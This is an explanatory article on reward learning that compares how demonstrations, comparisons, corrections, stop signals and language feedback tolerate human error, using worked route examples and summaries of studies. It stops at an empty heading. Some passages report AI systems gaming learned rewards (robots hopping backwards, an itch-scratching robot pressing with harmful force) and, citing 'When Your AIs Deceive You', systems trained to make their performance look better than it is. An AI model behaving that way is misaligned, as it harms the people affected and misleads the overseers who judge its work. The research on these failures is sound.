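# How well different kinds of human feedback withstand human error

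## What reward learning is and what it means to withstand error

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers from human behaviour what an artificial agent should aim for. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and adjusts to score higher. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the rule that produces the score, called the reward function. In reward learning, people demonstrate a task, choose between two attempts at it, grade an attempt, push a robot aside, switch it off, or explain in words what they want, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain what they did. Developers use reward learning on robots and, most prominently, on language models, where people mostly choose between two answers.

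People make mistakes in all of these kinds of feedback, and an error rate that is harmless in one can be ruinous in another.

### Why people do not simply write the reward down

Writing a reward function is hard even for practitioners. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 of them to tune the reward function of Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which a craft must land between two flags. The terms of the function were given, and participants had to choose only the eight weights. Five participants worked without special help and changed their weights about 50 times on average. Craft trained on their final versions landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The standard error was also 20 points, which with five people means roughly that one design worked and four failed. The other six participants saw a running score of how well their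 weights agreed with an expert's choices, and they averaged 63%.

A reward function that works in testing can still fail later. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers have particular situations in mind and check the robot's behaviour in those. The same reward function can then make the robot behave badly on a new type of terrain.

The failures matter because training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that nobody had in mind. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives examples from simulation. Humanoid robots could score well on walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In a care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Training searches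 for high scores under a learned reward function in the same way, so a mistake in someone's feedback can change how the robot moves.

### A robot, a room and a rug

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates reward learning with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. To put numbers on the example, suppose the owner gives 20 points for reaching the far side, subtracts 1 point for each step, and subtracts 3 more for each step on the rug. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, in this case one route through the room, and its reward is the sum of these points.

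| Route | Steps | Steps on the rug | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Cutting the corner | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| All the way round | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one:

regret = true reward of the best route − true reward of the route the robot takes

Now suppose the learner, the algorithm that infers the reward, gets the penalty for the rug wrong. As the error in its estimate grows smoothly, the regret rises in jumps. With any estimate above 2 points per step, whether 2.1 or 100, the robot still goes all the way round and the regret is zero. With an estimate between two thirds of a point and 2 points, it cuts the corner, for a regret of 1. Below two thirds of a point, it goes straight across, and the regret is 8.

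The estimate of 100 does no harm in this room, but it would in a room where a rug one step deep runs almost from wall to wall. Crossing that rug takes 6 steps and earns 11, while the detour takes 19 steps and earns 1. A robot with the inflated estimate takes the detour, so its regret is 10.

This is why Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured the error in the reward function's parameters instead of trying to bound lost performance in unknown environments. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objected that numerical distance can mislead in both directions. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers a lot but leaves the ranking of behaviours the same, whereas flipping the sign of a reward function with very small values hardly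 changes the numbers but reverses the ranking. Regret avoids this problem, but it depends on the environment.

### What people do and what the learner receives

Researchers call each kind of feedback a modality.

In a demonstration, the person performs the task, such as by steering the robot round the rug. The learner receives a whole trajectory and treats it as roughly the best the person could have shown. The trajectory provides a lot of information about that route but little about the rest of the room.

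In a pairwise comparison, the person watches two trajectories and picks the better one, and the learner receives only the choice. If both trajectories reach the far side and the person picks the one that avoids the rug, the choice rules out reward functions that make the rug attractive, but it doesn't show how much reaching the far side is worth, since both do.

A rating is a grade for a single trajectory, say from 1 to 10. The learner receives a number on the person's own scale, where the step from 6 to 7 may not mean the same as the step from 9 to 10.

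A person makes a physical correction while the robot is moving, for example by pushing it away from the rug. The learner receives a displacement at one moment and has to extend it into a complete improved route before comparing that route with the original.

A person gives a stop signal by switching the robot off. The learner receives the time of the stop and infers that standing still from then on was better than what the robot was about to do. It cannot infer from the stop what the robot should have done instead.

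Language feedback includes instructions such as "avoid the rug", descriptions, critiques and written rules. The learner has to work out which trajectories fit the words. A literal reading is not enough, because a robot that never moves also avoids the rug.

### Slips, biases and wrong assumptions

A random error is a slip with no consistent direction. For example, the owner means to pick the route around the rug but clicks on the wrong video. If that happens in one answer out of ten, a hundred answers to the same question split about 90 to 10, and the majority is still right.

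Systematic errors go in the same direction each time. Suppose the owner judges videos from a camera that doesn't capture the near corner of the rug. Cutting the corner then looks like a shortcut, and the owner prefers it no matter how many times they are asked. Hong and colleagues list some systematic biases from psychology, such as overvaluing rewards that come soon, underestimating inertia, and overestimating one's control over chance.

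Misspecification is a mismatch between the learner's model of the person and how the person behaves, and it can do damage even when the person makes no mistake. Suppose a sofa blocks the way around the rug during the demonstration, so the owner sensibly walks across the rug. A learner that counts the way around among the owner's options will conclude that the owner doesn't mind walking on the rug. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who could choose between two packets of peanuts but notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

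The categories overlap, since a bias that the learner does not model is also a misspecification, but they are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. A learner with an accurate model of the camera's blind spot could discount the answers that the blind spot affects, which it could not do just by collecting more answers from the same camera. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong enough model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

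### Measuring robustness

A natural first measure is how fast regret rises as the share of wrong feedback grows. Engineers call a slow rise without a sudden drop in performance graceful degradation. Hong and colleagues proved an encouraging result of this kind: under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a fixed multiple of the gap between the assumed and the real human behaviour. The main condition is roughly that once an option loses appeal as a reward parameter rises, it never regains that appeal as the parameter rises further. The bound applies to the parameters, however, and regret can still jump, as the rug example shows.

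The breakdown rate is the share of errors at which learning fails. For a choice between two options, its natural value is 50%, because beyond that point most answers are wrong. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, their training method learns the same reward function from noisy comparisons as from clean ones, as long as the error rate on every pair stays below 50%.

Averages can also hide the worst mistakes. Freedman and colleagues simulated 24 cases of each of five types of wrong assumption about the person's options, and measured the robot's regret, or how much worse it did than it would have with correct assumptions. The median regret was zero for all five types. But one type occasionally produced regrets about ten times as large as the maximum for the two types closest to it, because the robot inferred something like the opposite of the true reward.

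Researchers disagree about how much weight the worst case deserves. Hong and colleagues constructed tiny biases that cause very large errors in the learned reward, but argued that such biases are too contrived to expect in practice. Skalse and Abate required a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, and showed that standard models of human behaviour cannot provide one if the learner is even very slightly wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future. These results are compatible, because a method can do well on average without having a guarantee. Whether average performance or a guarantee matters more depends on what damage the robot could do.

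More data repairs the damage from random slips if they occur below the breakdown rate. But when people err because they can't see something, such as the hidden corner of the rug, more answers only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Two modalities can swap places between these measures. Let the robot choose only between going straight across (true reward 2) and all the way round (10), so that a wrong choice costs 8. In one house it copies a single demonstration. In another it follows the majority of 101 comparisons. The expected regret is then:

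| Chance that each piece of feedback is wrong | One demonstration | 101 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | about 0 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 7.8 |

Comparisons are far better than the demonstration at error rates up to 40%. A single wrong comparison almost never matters, whereas a single wrong demonstration causes the full loss of 8. But comparisons abruptly become much worse around 50%, while the demonstration worsens linearly and is the safer of the two at 60%. Extra comparisons help at 40% but hurt at 60%. Part of the contrast comes from quantity, because errors in a hundred demonstrations would average out too.

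A claim that one kind of feedback is robust means little unless it specifies the type of error and how its effect was measured. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained agents on one kind of simulated feedback at a time and scored them on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to optimal. In a small grid world with a cliff, demonstrations scored 80 and comparisons 59 when the learner's assumptions were right. When the simulated people were noisier than the learner assumed, demonstrations fell to 15 and comparisons only to 47. With ten runs each, the final order is uncertain, but the size of the fall for demonstrations is hard to dismiss. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse. In two simulated walking tasks, demonstrations started low and lost little, while comparisons and ratings lost more.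 This study added noise to the demonstrated movements and measured how well the learned reward correlated with the true one, so both the error and the measure differed from those in *MAVRL*.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

Suppose people answer 1,000 comparisons, 100 on each of ten pairs of routes. On nine pairs they are wrong 4% of the time. On the tenth, the only one that involves the rug, poor lighting makes them wrong 60% of the time. The overall error rate is only 9.6%, but the robot still drives over the rug because most answers on the tenth pair are wrong.

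Optimisation makes this worse, because it can lead a system to the cases where the reward function is wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. A system produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward function scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common outputs correctly, so a check on ordinary samples would find little wrong with it. But a system that maximises this score produces the third output every time, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.4.

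*CriticHack* (2026) reports a related pattern in robots trained on a learned visual reward. The robots succeeded at the task more often, but one kind of failure also became more common. The reward model's overall accuracy hid its poor performance on those cases.

A reward function can also be wrong about every route and do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to each route's total makes every total wrong but leaves the ranking intact, so optimisation gives the same result. An error matters if it favours some behaviour over a better one, and it can do harm even when the best behaviour still scores highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a middling score for a bad output can stall training near that output for a while.

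## A common model of feedback and the places where errors enter

A click on a video, a push on a robot's arm and the words "avoid the rug" are very different kinds of data, so comparing the effects of mistakes in them requires a description that fits them all. Jeon and colleagues proposed one called reward-rational implicit choice, which treats every piece of feedback as a choice among options and assumes the person probably picked a good one. The choice is often implicit. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it run, and the learner can draw conclusions from that decision even though nobody asked the person to choose.

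The learner needs two things to read feedback in this way. The choice set, C, contains the options it assumes the person had. The grounding function, ψ, turns each option into a trajectory, or into a range of possible trajectories. Grounding is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and a sentence or a button press has no score of its own. If r is the reward function the person cares about, the probability that they pick option c is

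P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The learner computes the right-hand side for every option in C and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity, the person always picks the best option.

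If the three routes across the room with the rug are worth 2, 9 and 10 points and β is 0.5, the formula predicts that the owner demonstrates the best route 62% of the time, cuts the corner 37% of the time and walks straight across the rug 1% of the time. The more points a mistake loses, the less often the owner is predicted to make it.

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula on the grounds that, of all the probability distributions in which a person's choices fall short of the best option by a given average amount, it gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds the fewest further assumptions. That is a good reason to use the formula when we know only that average, but it doesn't show that people err in this way. Someone who accidentally clicks on the wrong video is as likely to do so when one route is far better as when the two are nearly equal. Simulations also differ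 in whether errors depend on the gap between the options. Metz and colleagues disturbed the underlying rewards, which mostly changes the answers on near-ties, whereas the earlier work they built on flipped 10% of answers regardless of the gap.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the formula as the standard model of human choice. Developers usually fix β at a single value for all feedback, and a wrong value causes additional problems.

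The learner starts with a prior probability P(r) for each candidate reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

For two candidate reward functions, this means multiplying the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities of the person's choice under each. Each further piece of feedback, of any kind, multiplies the odds again, as long as the pieces are independent given the reward function.

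### What each kind of feedback is a choice between

Jeon and colleagues gave a choice set and a grounding for each of these kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Choice set | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to include the push |
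| Switching off | Press the button or do nothing | Off: the trajectory so far, then standing still. Nothing: the planned trajectory |
| Language | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All trajectories that fit the words, each equally likely |
| Approval or punishment | Approve or punish | Approval: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person expected it to do |

Comparisons show people the options they are choosing from, while demonstrations, corrections, stop signals and language leave the options implied. Jeon and colleagues call an implied choice set risky because the learner may be wrong about what it contains, but it also lets a demonstrator search through far more routes than anyone could show on a screen.

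For demonstrations, the search is also a computational problem. Applied directly, the formula requires a sum over a huge and possibly infinite set of trajectories (*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, 2025), so developers use substitutes, each based on a different guess about what the demonstrator turned down. Metz and colleagues trained their learner as if the demonstrator had preferred the demonstration to random behaviour. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), Larian, Lin and colleagues treated the demonstration as a choice between actions at each step.

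A correction can also be modeled with different choice sets. If the set contains every possible push, the learner infers that the person's push was about the best available. Larian and colleagues include only the original and corrected trajectories, so the learner infers only that the push was an improvement. This weaker inference is safer when people are clumsy, because a push can easily be too hard or badly aimed and still improve the trajectory.

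When the feedback is language, a choice set that includes "stay where you are" keeps the learner from obeying "avoid the rug" by standing still. Someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and the learner can take into account that the person didn't.

### Where an error can enter

People can slip when giving any kind of feedback, and slips are the only errors the formula accounts for, through β. The other errors are in the learner's assumptions.

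A wrong choice set is mainly a danger where the options are implied. It distorts the formula's predictions because every option in the set gets a share of the probability. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of two equally good paths to a goal, one on the left and one on the right, each with a probability of 0.5. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers the predicted probability of going left to 0.25, though nothing about the person has changed. With stop signals, the most likely mistake is to treat inaction as a choice to let the robot carry on, when the person may have been looking the other way or too far from the button.

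The set can also be wrong about which other kinds of feedback the person had available. An owner who switches the robot off when they could have pushed it aside has revealed that no push would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues simulated a learner that used this extra information. It outperformed a learner that ignored the information if the simulated person chose sensibly between the two kinds of feedback, but using the information led to high regret if the person chose between them at random.

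A wrong grounding is most likely where the learner has to construct a trajectory it hasn't been shown, as with corrections, stop signals, language and punishment. The table's reading of punishment comes from an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal, scoring each step from −50 to 50. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route. People whose dog had previously behaved badly gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8, while those whose dog had behaved well gave it −10.8. A learner that treated these scores as direct measures of the step's quality would conclude that the same step was both good and bad. Expectation can't fully explain the scores, though, because people whose dog had taken the mediocre route all along gave the step −18.3, even though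 they had reason to expect it.

Baur and colleagues model stop signals differently from Jeon and colleagues. They assume that a stop becomes more likely as the robot's mistakes accumulate, so the person need not have compared standing still with carrying on. A stop is then evidence against what the robot has already done, whereas in the table it is evidence against what the robot was about to do.

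Grounding errors may affect even comparisons and demonstrations, where each trajectory stands for itself, because people may not be judging what the learner assumes they are judging. Most methods assume that people add up the reward within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second. When Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid world, a model based on the quality of the decisions predicted those preferences better than one based on total reward.

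Evaluators may also see only part of each trajectory, in which case they compare what they imagine happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that, under certain conditions, training on such comparisons is guaranteed to produce systems that make their performance look better than it is, go to excessive lengths to make a good impression, or both.

Finally, the person may care about something that none of the learner's candidate reward functions can express. This can affect every kind of feedback, because the gap is in the list of candidates. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm that carried cups and could represent efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. They then gave it a demonstration of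 keeping the cup away from a person's body, for which the arm had no term.

Their learner inferred β along with the reward function. It found the right weights and a high β after a demonstration of keeping the cup near the table. After the demonstration about the person's body, it spread its probability over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β. A low β can therefore indicate that no candidate fits. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this check can fail when a wrong candidate explains the feedback fairly well, because the learner then treats the mismatch as slight noise. A single comparison should be especially poor at revealing a misfit, since almost any list of candidates contains one that agrees with a yes-or-no answer.

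### Hard and soft constraints

When β is infinite, the formula leaves no room for slips, and each piece of feedback becomes a hard constraint:

r(ψ(chosen option)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every option c in C

The learner discards every reward function that violates the inequality. One demonstration produces many inequalities because it beats every alternative, while a comparison or a stop produces only one. In a small grid world with five pieces of feedback of each kind, Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations left the least reward ambiguity (the smallest range of reward functions that still fit). With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Enough comparisons can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones that no competent demonstrator would show.

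These rankings assume a teacher who never errs. With hard constraints, a single wrong answer permanently rules out the true reward function. *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring* (2021) gives the probability that the true function remains after a series of answers as the product of the probabilities that each answer was correct. If people are right 95% of the time, that probability is 60% after ten answers and about 0.6% after a hundred. Extra data normally helps against random errors, but here it makes losing the true function more likely.

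Soft constraints use a finite β. A wrong answer makes a wrong reward function more likely, but the true one keeps some probability, which later correct answers can raise.

Hard constraints can also be made to tolerate wrong answers. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons in batches and kept every reward function that agreed with enough of the answers in each batch. They proved that this never discards the true reward function if no batch contains more wrong answers than the method allows for. In a simulated walking task, their method scored 459 with no wrong answers and 417 when 30% were wrong, while a standard method based on soft comparisons fell from 444 to 277. Xie and colleagues had set the tolerance to the true error rate, which a real learner wouldn't know. But in another test with 20% wrong answers, setting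 the tolerance to 30% did little harm, while setting it to zero did a lot.

The soft method may have done so badly because Xie and colleagues flipped answers at random, whereas the formula assumes that people rarely err when one option is much better. When the gap between options is large, a single error can count against the true reward function almost as heavily under a soft constraint as under a hard one. Suppose β is 2, the better trajectory is worth 5 points more, and a rival reward function reverses that gap. A single misclick then multiplies the odds of the rival over the true reward function by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Undoing this takes five correct answers on pairs that are one point apart, if the rival reverses those gaps too.

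### Ten routes

A small example shows the difference between how often an error happens and how much harm it does. There are ten routes, A to J. The true reward function gives 1 point to route A and 0 to the rest, while a rival reward function gives its only point to route B. The person follows the formula with β = 2, and the learner knows this.

In a demonstration, route A has weight e² ≈ 7.4 and each of the other nine has weight 1, for a total of 16.4. In a comparison of A with B, the total is 8.4.

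| The person chooses | In a demonstration | In a comparison of A with B | Odds of the rival against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 88% | divided by 7.4 |
| B | 6% | 12% | multiplied by 7.4 |
| One of the other eight | 49% | – | unchanged |

Choosing B favors the rival reward function over the true one by the same factor, e², in both cases. B has a weight of e² under the rival and 1 under the true function, and the totals cancel because they are the same under both. But this choice is twice as common in comparisons, at 12% against 6%.

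Counting mistakes gives the opposite impression because it includes demonstrations that don't help decide between A and B. People demonstrate something other than the best route 55% of the time and get the comparison wrong only 12% of the time. But most of the bad demonstrations show one of the eight routes that both reward functions score at 0, so they don't change the odds. Among the choices that do change the odds, 88% are right in both kinds of feedback. For this question, a demonstration is equivalent to a comparison that goes unanswered about half the time.

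An error rate therefore means little until we know what the learner concludes from each error, which depends on the reward functions the learner is considering. Suppose there are ten candidates, each favouring a different route and each starting with a probability of 10%. A mistaken demonstration of B raises the candidate that favours B to 45%, while a mistaken comparison raises it only to 18%. Demonstrations of the other eight routes now also do harm, because each supports a different wrong candidate. But these errors are spread across eight candidates, so route A still stands out over many demonstrations.

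With hard constraints, the same person's errors would probably soon make the learner rule out the truth. After 20 comparisons of A with B, there is only an 8% chance that the truth has not been ruled out. With the soft formula and even starting odds, the rival is at least as probable as the truth after 20 comparisons in fewer than one case in 10,000. Hard constraints are even worse for demonstrations, where the truth has only a 9% chance of surviving three. A demonstration of route C did not change the odds between A and B under the soft formula, but under hard constraints it counts as proof that C is at least as good as A.

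The soft formula protects the learner only while its assumptions hold. Suppose a locked door blocks route A and the learner doesn't know. The person then picks at random among nine routes worth nothing to them, so they demonstrate B about 11% of the time. They never demonstrate A, so no demonstration can correct the learner's error. After 90 demonstrations, about ten will have shown B, and the odds of the rival will have grown by a factor of e²⁰, or almost 500 million. A comparison would have shown route A on the screen, so the person could have chosen it despite the locked door.

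## How much noise the learner should expect from each kind of feedback

Developers who use a single β for all feedback often choose it without measuring how reliable people are. Some leave β out, which is the same as setting it to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this does any harm. It plausibly could, because demonstrating a whole task by steering a robot can be much harder than choosing between two finished routes. A learner that assumes both kinds of feedback are equally reliable would then give the demonstrations too much weight.

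### Fitting β to a known reward

To fit β, Ghosal and colleagues gave the person a reward function and asked them to give feedback as if that reward were their own. The learner was also given this calibration reward, so it could calculate which choices were mistakes and how many points each one lost. It then set β to the value that made the person's choices most probable.

Suppose someone compares routes that differ by 1 point and picks the better one 80 times out of 100. The odds of a right answer are 4 to 1. In the formula these odds equal e^β, so β is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the routes had differed by 2 points, the same 80 right answers would give a β of 0.7. The error rate alone doesn't determine β, so the learner also has to know the calibration reward.

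The simulations used a grid of 100 tiles in four colours, and the learner had to work out what each colour was worth. Simulated people gave five pieces of feedback on each of four calibration rewards. The learner fitted β to these 20 pieces and then used five more to infer a new reward. Regret ran from 0, for a robot that knew the true reward, to 1, for a robot that moved at random. For stop signals, the simulated person saw the robot's whole planned route and chose where it should end, choosing among many stopping points rather than just whether to stop it.

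The learner with a fitted β did about as well as one that knew the true value, whether the feedback was demonstrations, comparisons or stops. A learner that always assumed a β of 1 did much worse when people were noisier than that, but its regret was close to that of the other two when people were more reliable.

Twenty pieces of feedback were enough here partly because the simulated people followed the formula exactly. Even then, twenty can give a misleading estimate of β. Someone who gets 16 of 20 one-point comparisons right has a fitted β of 1.4, and two more lucky answers would raise it to 2.2. If all 20 are right, the best-fitting β is infinite, and the learner again treats the feedback as hard constraints.

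### Why guessing too high does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues support their results with three propositions about the learner's estimate, which they write as β̂.

According to one of them, if people never err, the true reward function is among the best explanations of their feedback whatever β̂ is, so a low guess does no damage. This is too strong as stated. Suppose route A is truly 1 point better than route B, and a rival reward function makes it 2 points better. A perfect person picks A, and the rival explains that choice better at any finite β̂ above zero because it gives A a higher probability. The proof overlooks the formula's denominator. A weaker claim does hold. A perfect person's choice is at least as likely under the true reward function as under random choice, so it can't favour a rival that is indifferent between the options over the true one.

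Another proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as β̂ rises. When β̂ is zero it ignores the feedback, and when β̂ is infinite it treats the feedback as a hard constraint. The proof covers only these two extremes.

The last proposition deals with mistakes. If a choice loses some amount of reward compared with the best option, then

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β̂ · reward lost)

For a mistake that loses 5 points, this probability is at most 0.7% when β̂ is 1 and at most 0.005% when β̂ is 2. A higher β̂ makes the learner treat an ordinary mistake as stronger evidence against the true reward function.

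When the learner overestimates β, a few wrong answers can outweigh a larger number of right ones. Suppose route A is again 1 point better than route B, and the rival reward function rates them equal, so it predicts each answer half the time. The person's real β is 1, so they pick A 73% of the time, but the learner assumes a β of 4 and expects A 98% of the time. Each right answer then multiplies the odds in favor of the true reward function by 1.96, and each wrong answer divides them by 28. The person gives fewer than three right answers for every wrong one, and even three right answers multiply the odds by only 7.6. As the answers come in, the learner therefore grows more certain that the routes are equally good.

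The table gives the typical effect (the geometric mean) of ten answers on the odds of the truth against this rival:

| Person's real β | Learner assumes β = 1 | Learner assumes β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | multiplied by 3 | divided by 55 |
| 4 | multiplied by 37 | multiplied by about 420 |

Assuming too low a β slows learning, but assuming too high a β can make the learner move toward the wrong answer. In this example, that happens for a person with a β of 1 once the assumed β exceeds about 2.2.

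The example works only if the learner can't shrink the gap between the routes to, say, a quarter of a point, which would cancel the error in β. Ghosal and colleagues limited such rescaling by giving all candidate reward functions the same overall size. A reward model whose scale isn't fixed could compensate for a wrong β if the error were the same for all feedback, but not if β were too high for demonstrations and right for comparisons.

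In the simulations, guessing β too low hardly affected regret, but it increased the squared error in the reward parameters. Like the inflated penalty for the rug, such an error can be harmless in one room and harmful in another. Even so, the advice to err on the low side when β is uncertain seems right, at least where a confident mistake is worse than slow learning. Some experiments also used enormous overestimates. When learning from demonstrations failed badly in the cliff world of Baur and colleagues, the learner had assumed a β of 10 for demonstrators whose real β was 0.1.

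### People with biases

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases while the learner still assumed their errors were only random noise. Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards. People with an "extremal" bias paid attention to the most intense moments of a route and neglected the rest. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it.

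With demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret for the short-sighted and extremal biases but not for optimism. When people had the first two biases at once, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the last two figures are hard to tell apart, but in other settings the learner that knew the bias often had much lower regret than the one that fitted β. Fitting β also helped with short-sighted comparisons, over a narrower range of short-sightedness, but made little difference with short-sighted stops.

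Fitting β works poorly for optimism, partly because a value fitted on one reward often doesn't suit another. The fitted value varied a lot between rewards for optimists and very little for short-sighted people. Strong optimism also produced behaviour that the formula couldn't closely match with any candidate reward. When people were so short-sighted that they valued a reward one step away at a tenth of its worth, the learner did worse than one that knew the bias, even though β was stable and the match was close. Nearly all the candidate rewards explained such behaviour equally well.

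A lower β makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from each piece of feedback, but it doesn't correct a bias. Weaker conclusions are useful when there are only five pieces of feedback, as in these simulations, but probably not when there are hundreds biased in the same direction.

### Which kind of feedback is most informative

Ghosal and colleagues gave all the modalities the same β and calculated how much the learner could expect to learn from the best question of each kind. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high but less informative when it was low, even though a person giving a demonstration picks from every possible route instead of two.

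A simplified version of their toy case shows why. It has 100 routes and four equally likely candidate reward functions. Each function gives 1 point to a different route and 0 to all the others, so 96 routes score 0 under every function. In a demonstration, the person picks from all 100 routes, while in a comparison, the learner shows them two of the four routes that can score a point.

The measure is the expected information gain, meaning the average amount by which an answer reduces the learner's uncertainty. Its unit is the bit, the information in the result of a fair coin toss, and it takes 2 bits to identify one of four equally likely candidates. For this example the formulas are

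comparison: ½ · (1 − h(p)), with p = e^β / (e^β + 1)

demonstration: [e^β · log₂(4e^β / (e^β + 3)) + 3 · log₂(4 / (e^β + 3))] / (e^β + 99)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer.

| β | Chance that a demonstration shows the person's favourite | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.61 | 0.44 |
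| 10 | 99.6% | 2.0 | 0.50 |

At a β of 1, about 94% of demonstrations show one of the 96 indifferent routes and, as in the example with ten routes, leave the odds unchanged. A comparison leaves those routes out. At a β of 10, the person almost always demonstrates their favourite, and that one demonstration identifies it. A comparison can never yield more than half a bit here, because half the time the person's favourite isn't one of the two routes shown and the answer is random.

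In this example, the two kinds of feedback perform equally well at a β of about 3.5. Adding more indifferent routes would raise that value. If the learner had already narrowed the field to two candidates, asking for a comparison of their favourites would be better at every finite β, since the learner would not risk asking about the wrong pair.

With the same numbers, overestimating β makes a learner overconfident in demonstrations. At a β of 1, the person shows their own favourite 2.7% of the time and one of the other three favourites 2.9% of the time. When the learner sees a favourite, the matching reward function is therefore the right one 48% of the time. A learner that correctly assumes a β of 1 is 48% sure of it, but a learner that assumes a β of 4 is 95% sure.

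A learner that chooses its own questions uses β twice, to decide what to ask and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues studied the two uses separately. In one simulation, the person was nearly random in demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable in comparisons (β = 10). Using the right values to choose questions mattered a great deal there, because they showed the learner that it should ask for comparisons. When it interpreted those comparisons, the default β of 1 only made it underestimate their reliability. In another simulation, the learner assumed a β of 10 for everything, while the real values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. It still asked mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable kind, and more of the damage came from trusting them too much than from its choice of questions.

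These results are evidence against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons regardless of the task. However, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't account for the time and effort each kind of feedback takes. If someone can answer ten comparisons in the time it takes to give one demonstration, comparisons could be the better use of that time even when each one is less informative.

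### The user study

Seven people aged 21 to 58 gave feedback in the same kind of coloured grid. For each of five rewards, they gave five demonstrations and five comparisons, with the value of each colour shown on screen. To test the learner on one reward, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four.

Using the fitted β instead of a default of 1 lowered regret for demonstrations alone (p = 0.02), and most clearly when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The fitted β made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

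This is decent evidence that fitting β can help with real mistakes, but it can't show that demonstrations are noisier than comparisons in general, because the study made the demonstrations hard on purpose. The marker moved six steps a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed no key. Comparisons had no time limit and came with a count of the steps spent on each colour. Everyone also finished the demonstrations before starting the comparisons, so they knew the task better by then. The 35 trials came from only seven people, and trials from the same person are not independent, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

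Calibration is also limited because participants had to pretend to hold a reward that they read off a screen. Someone judging which of two replies is more tactful has no table of points to consult and could be much less consistent, or more consistent. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to obtain β in practice.

### Estimating reliability without calibration tasks

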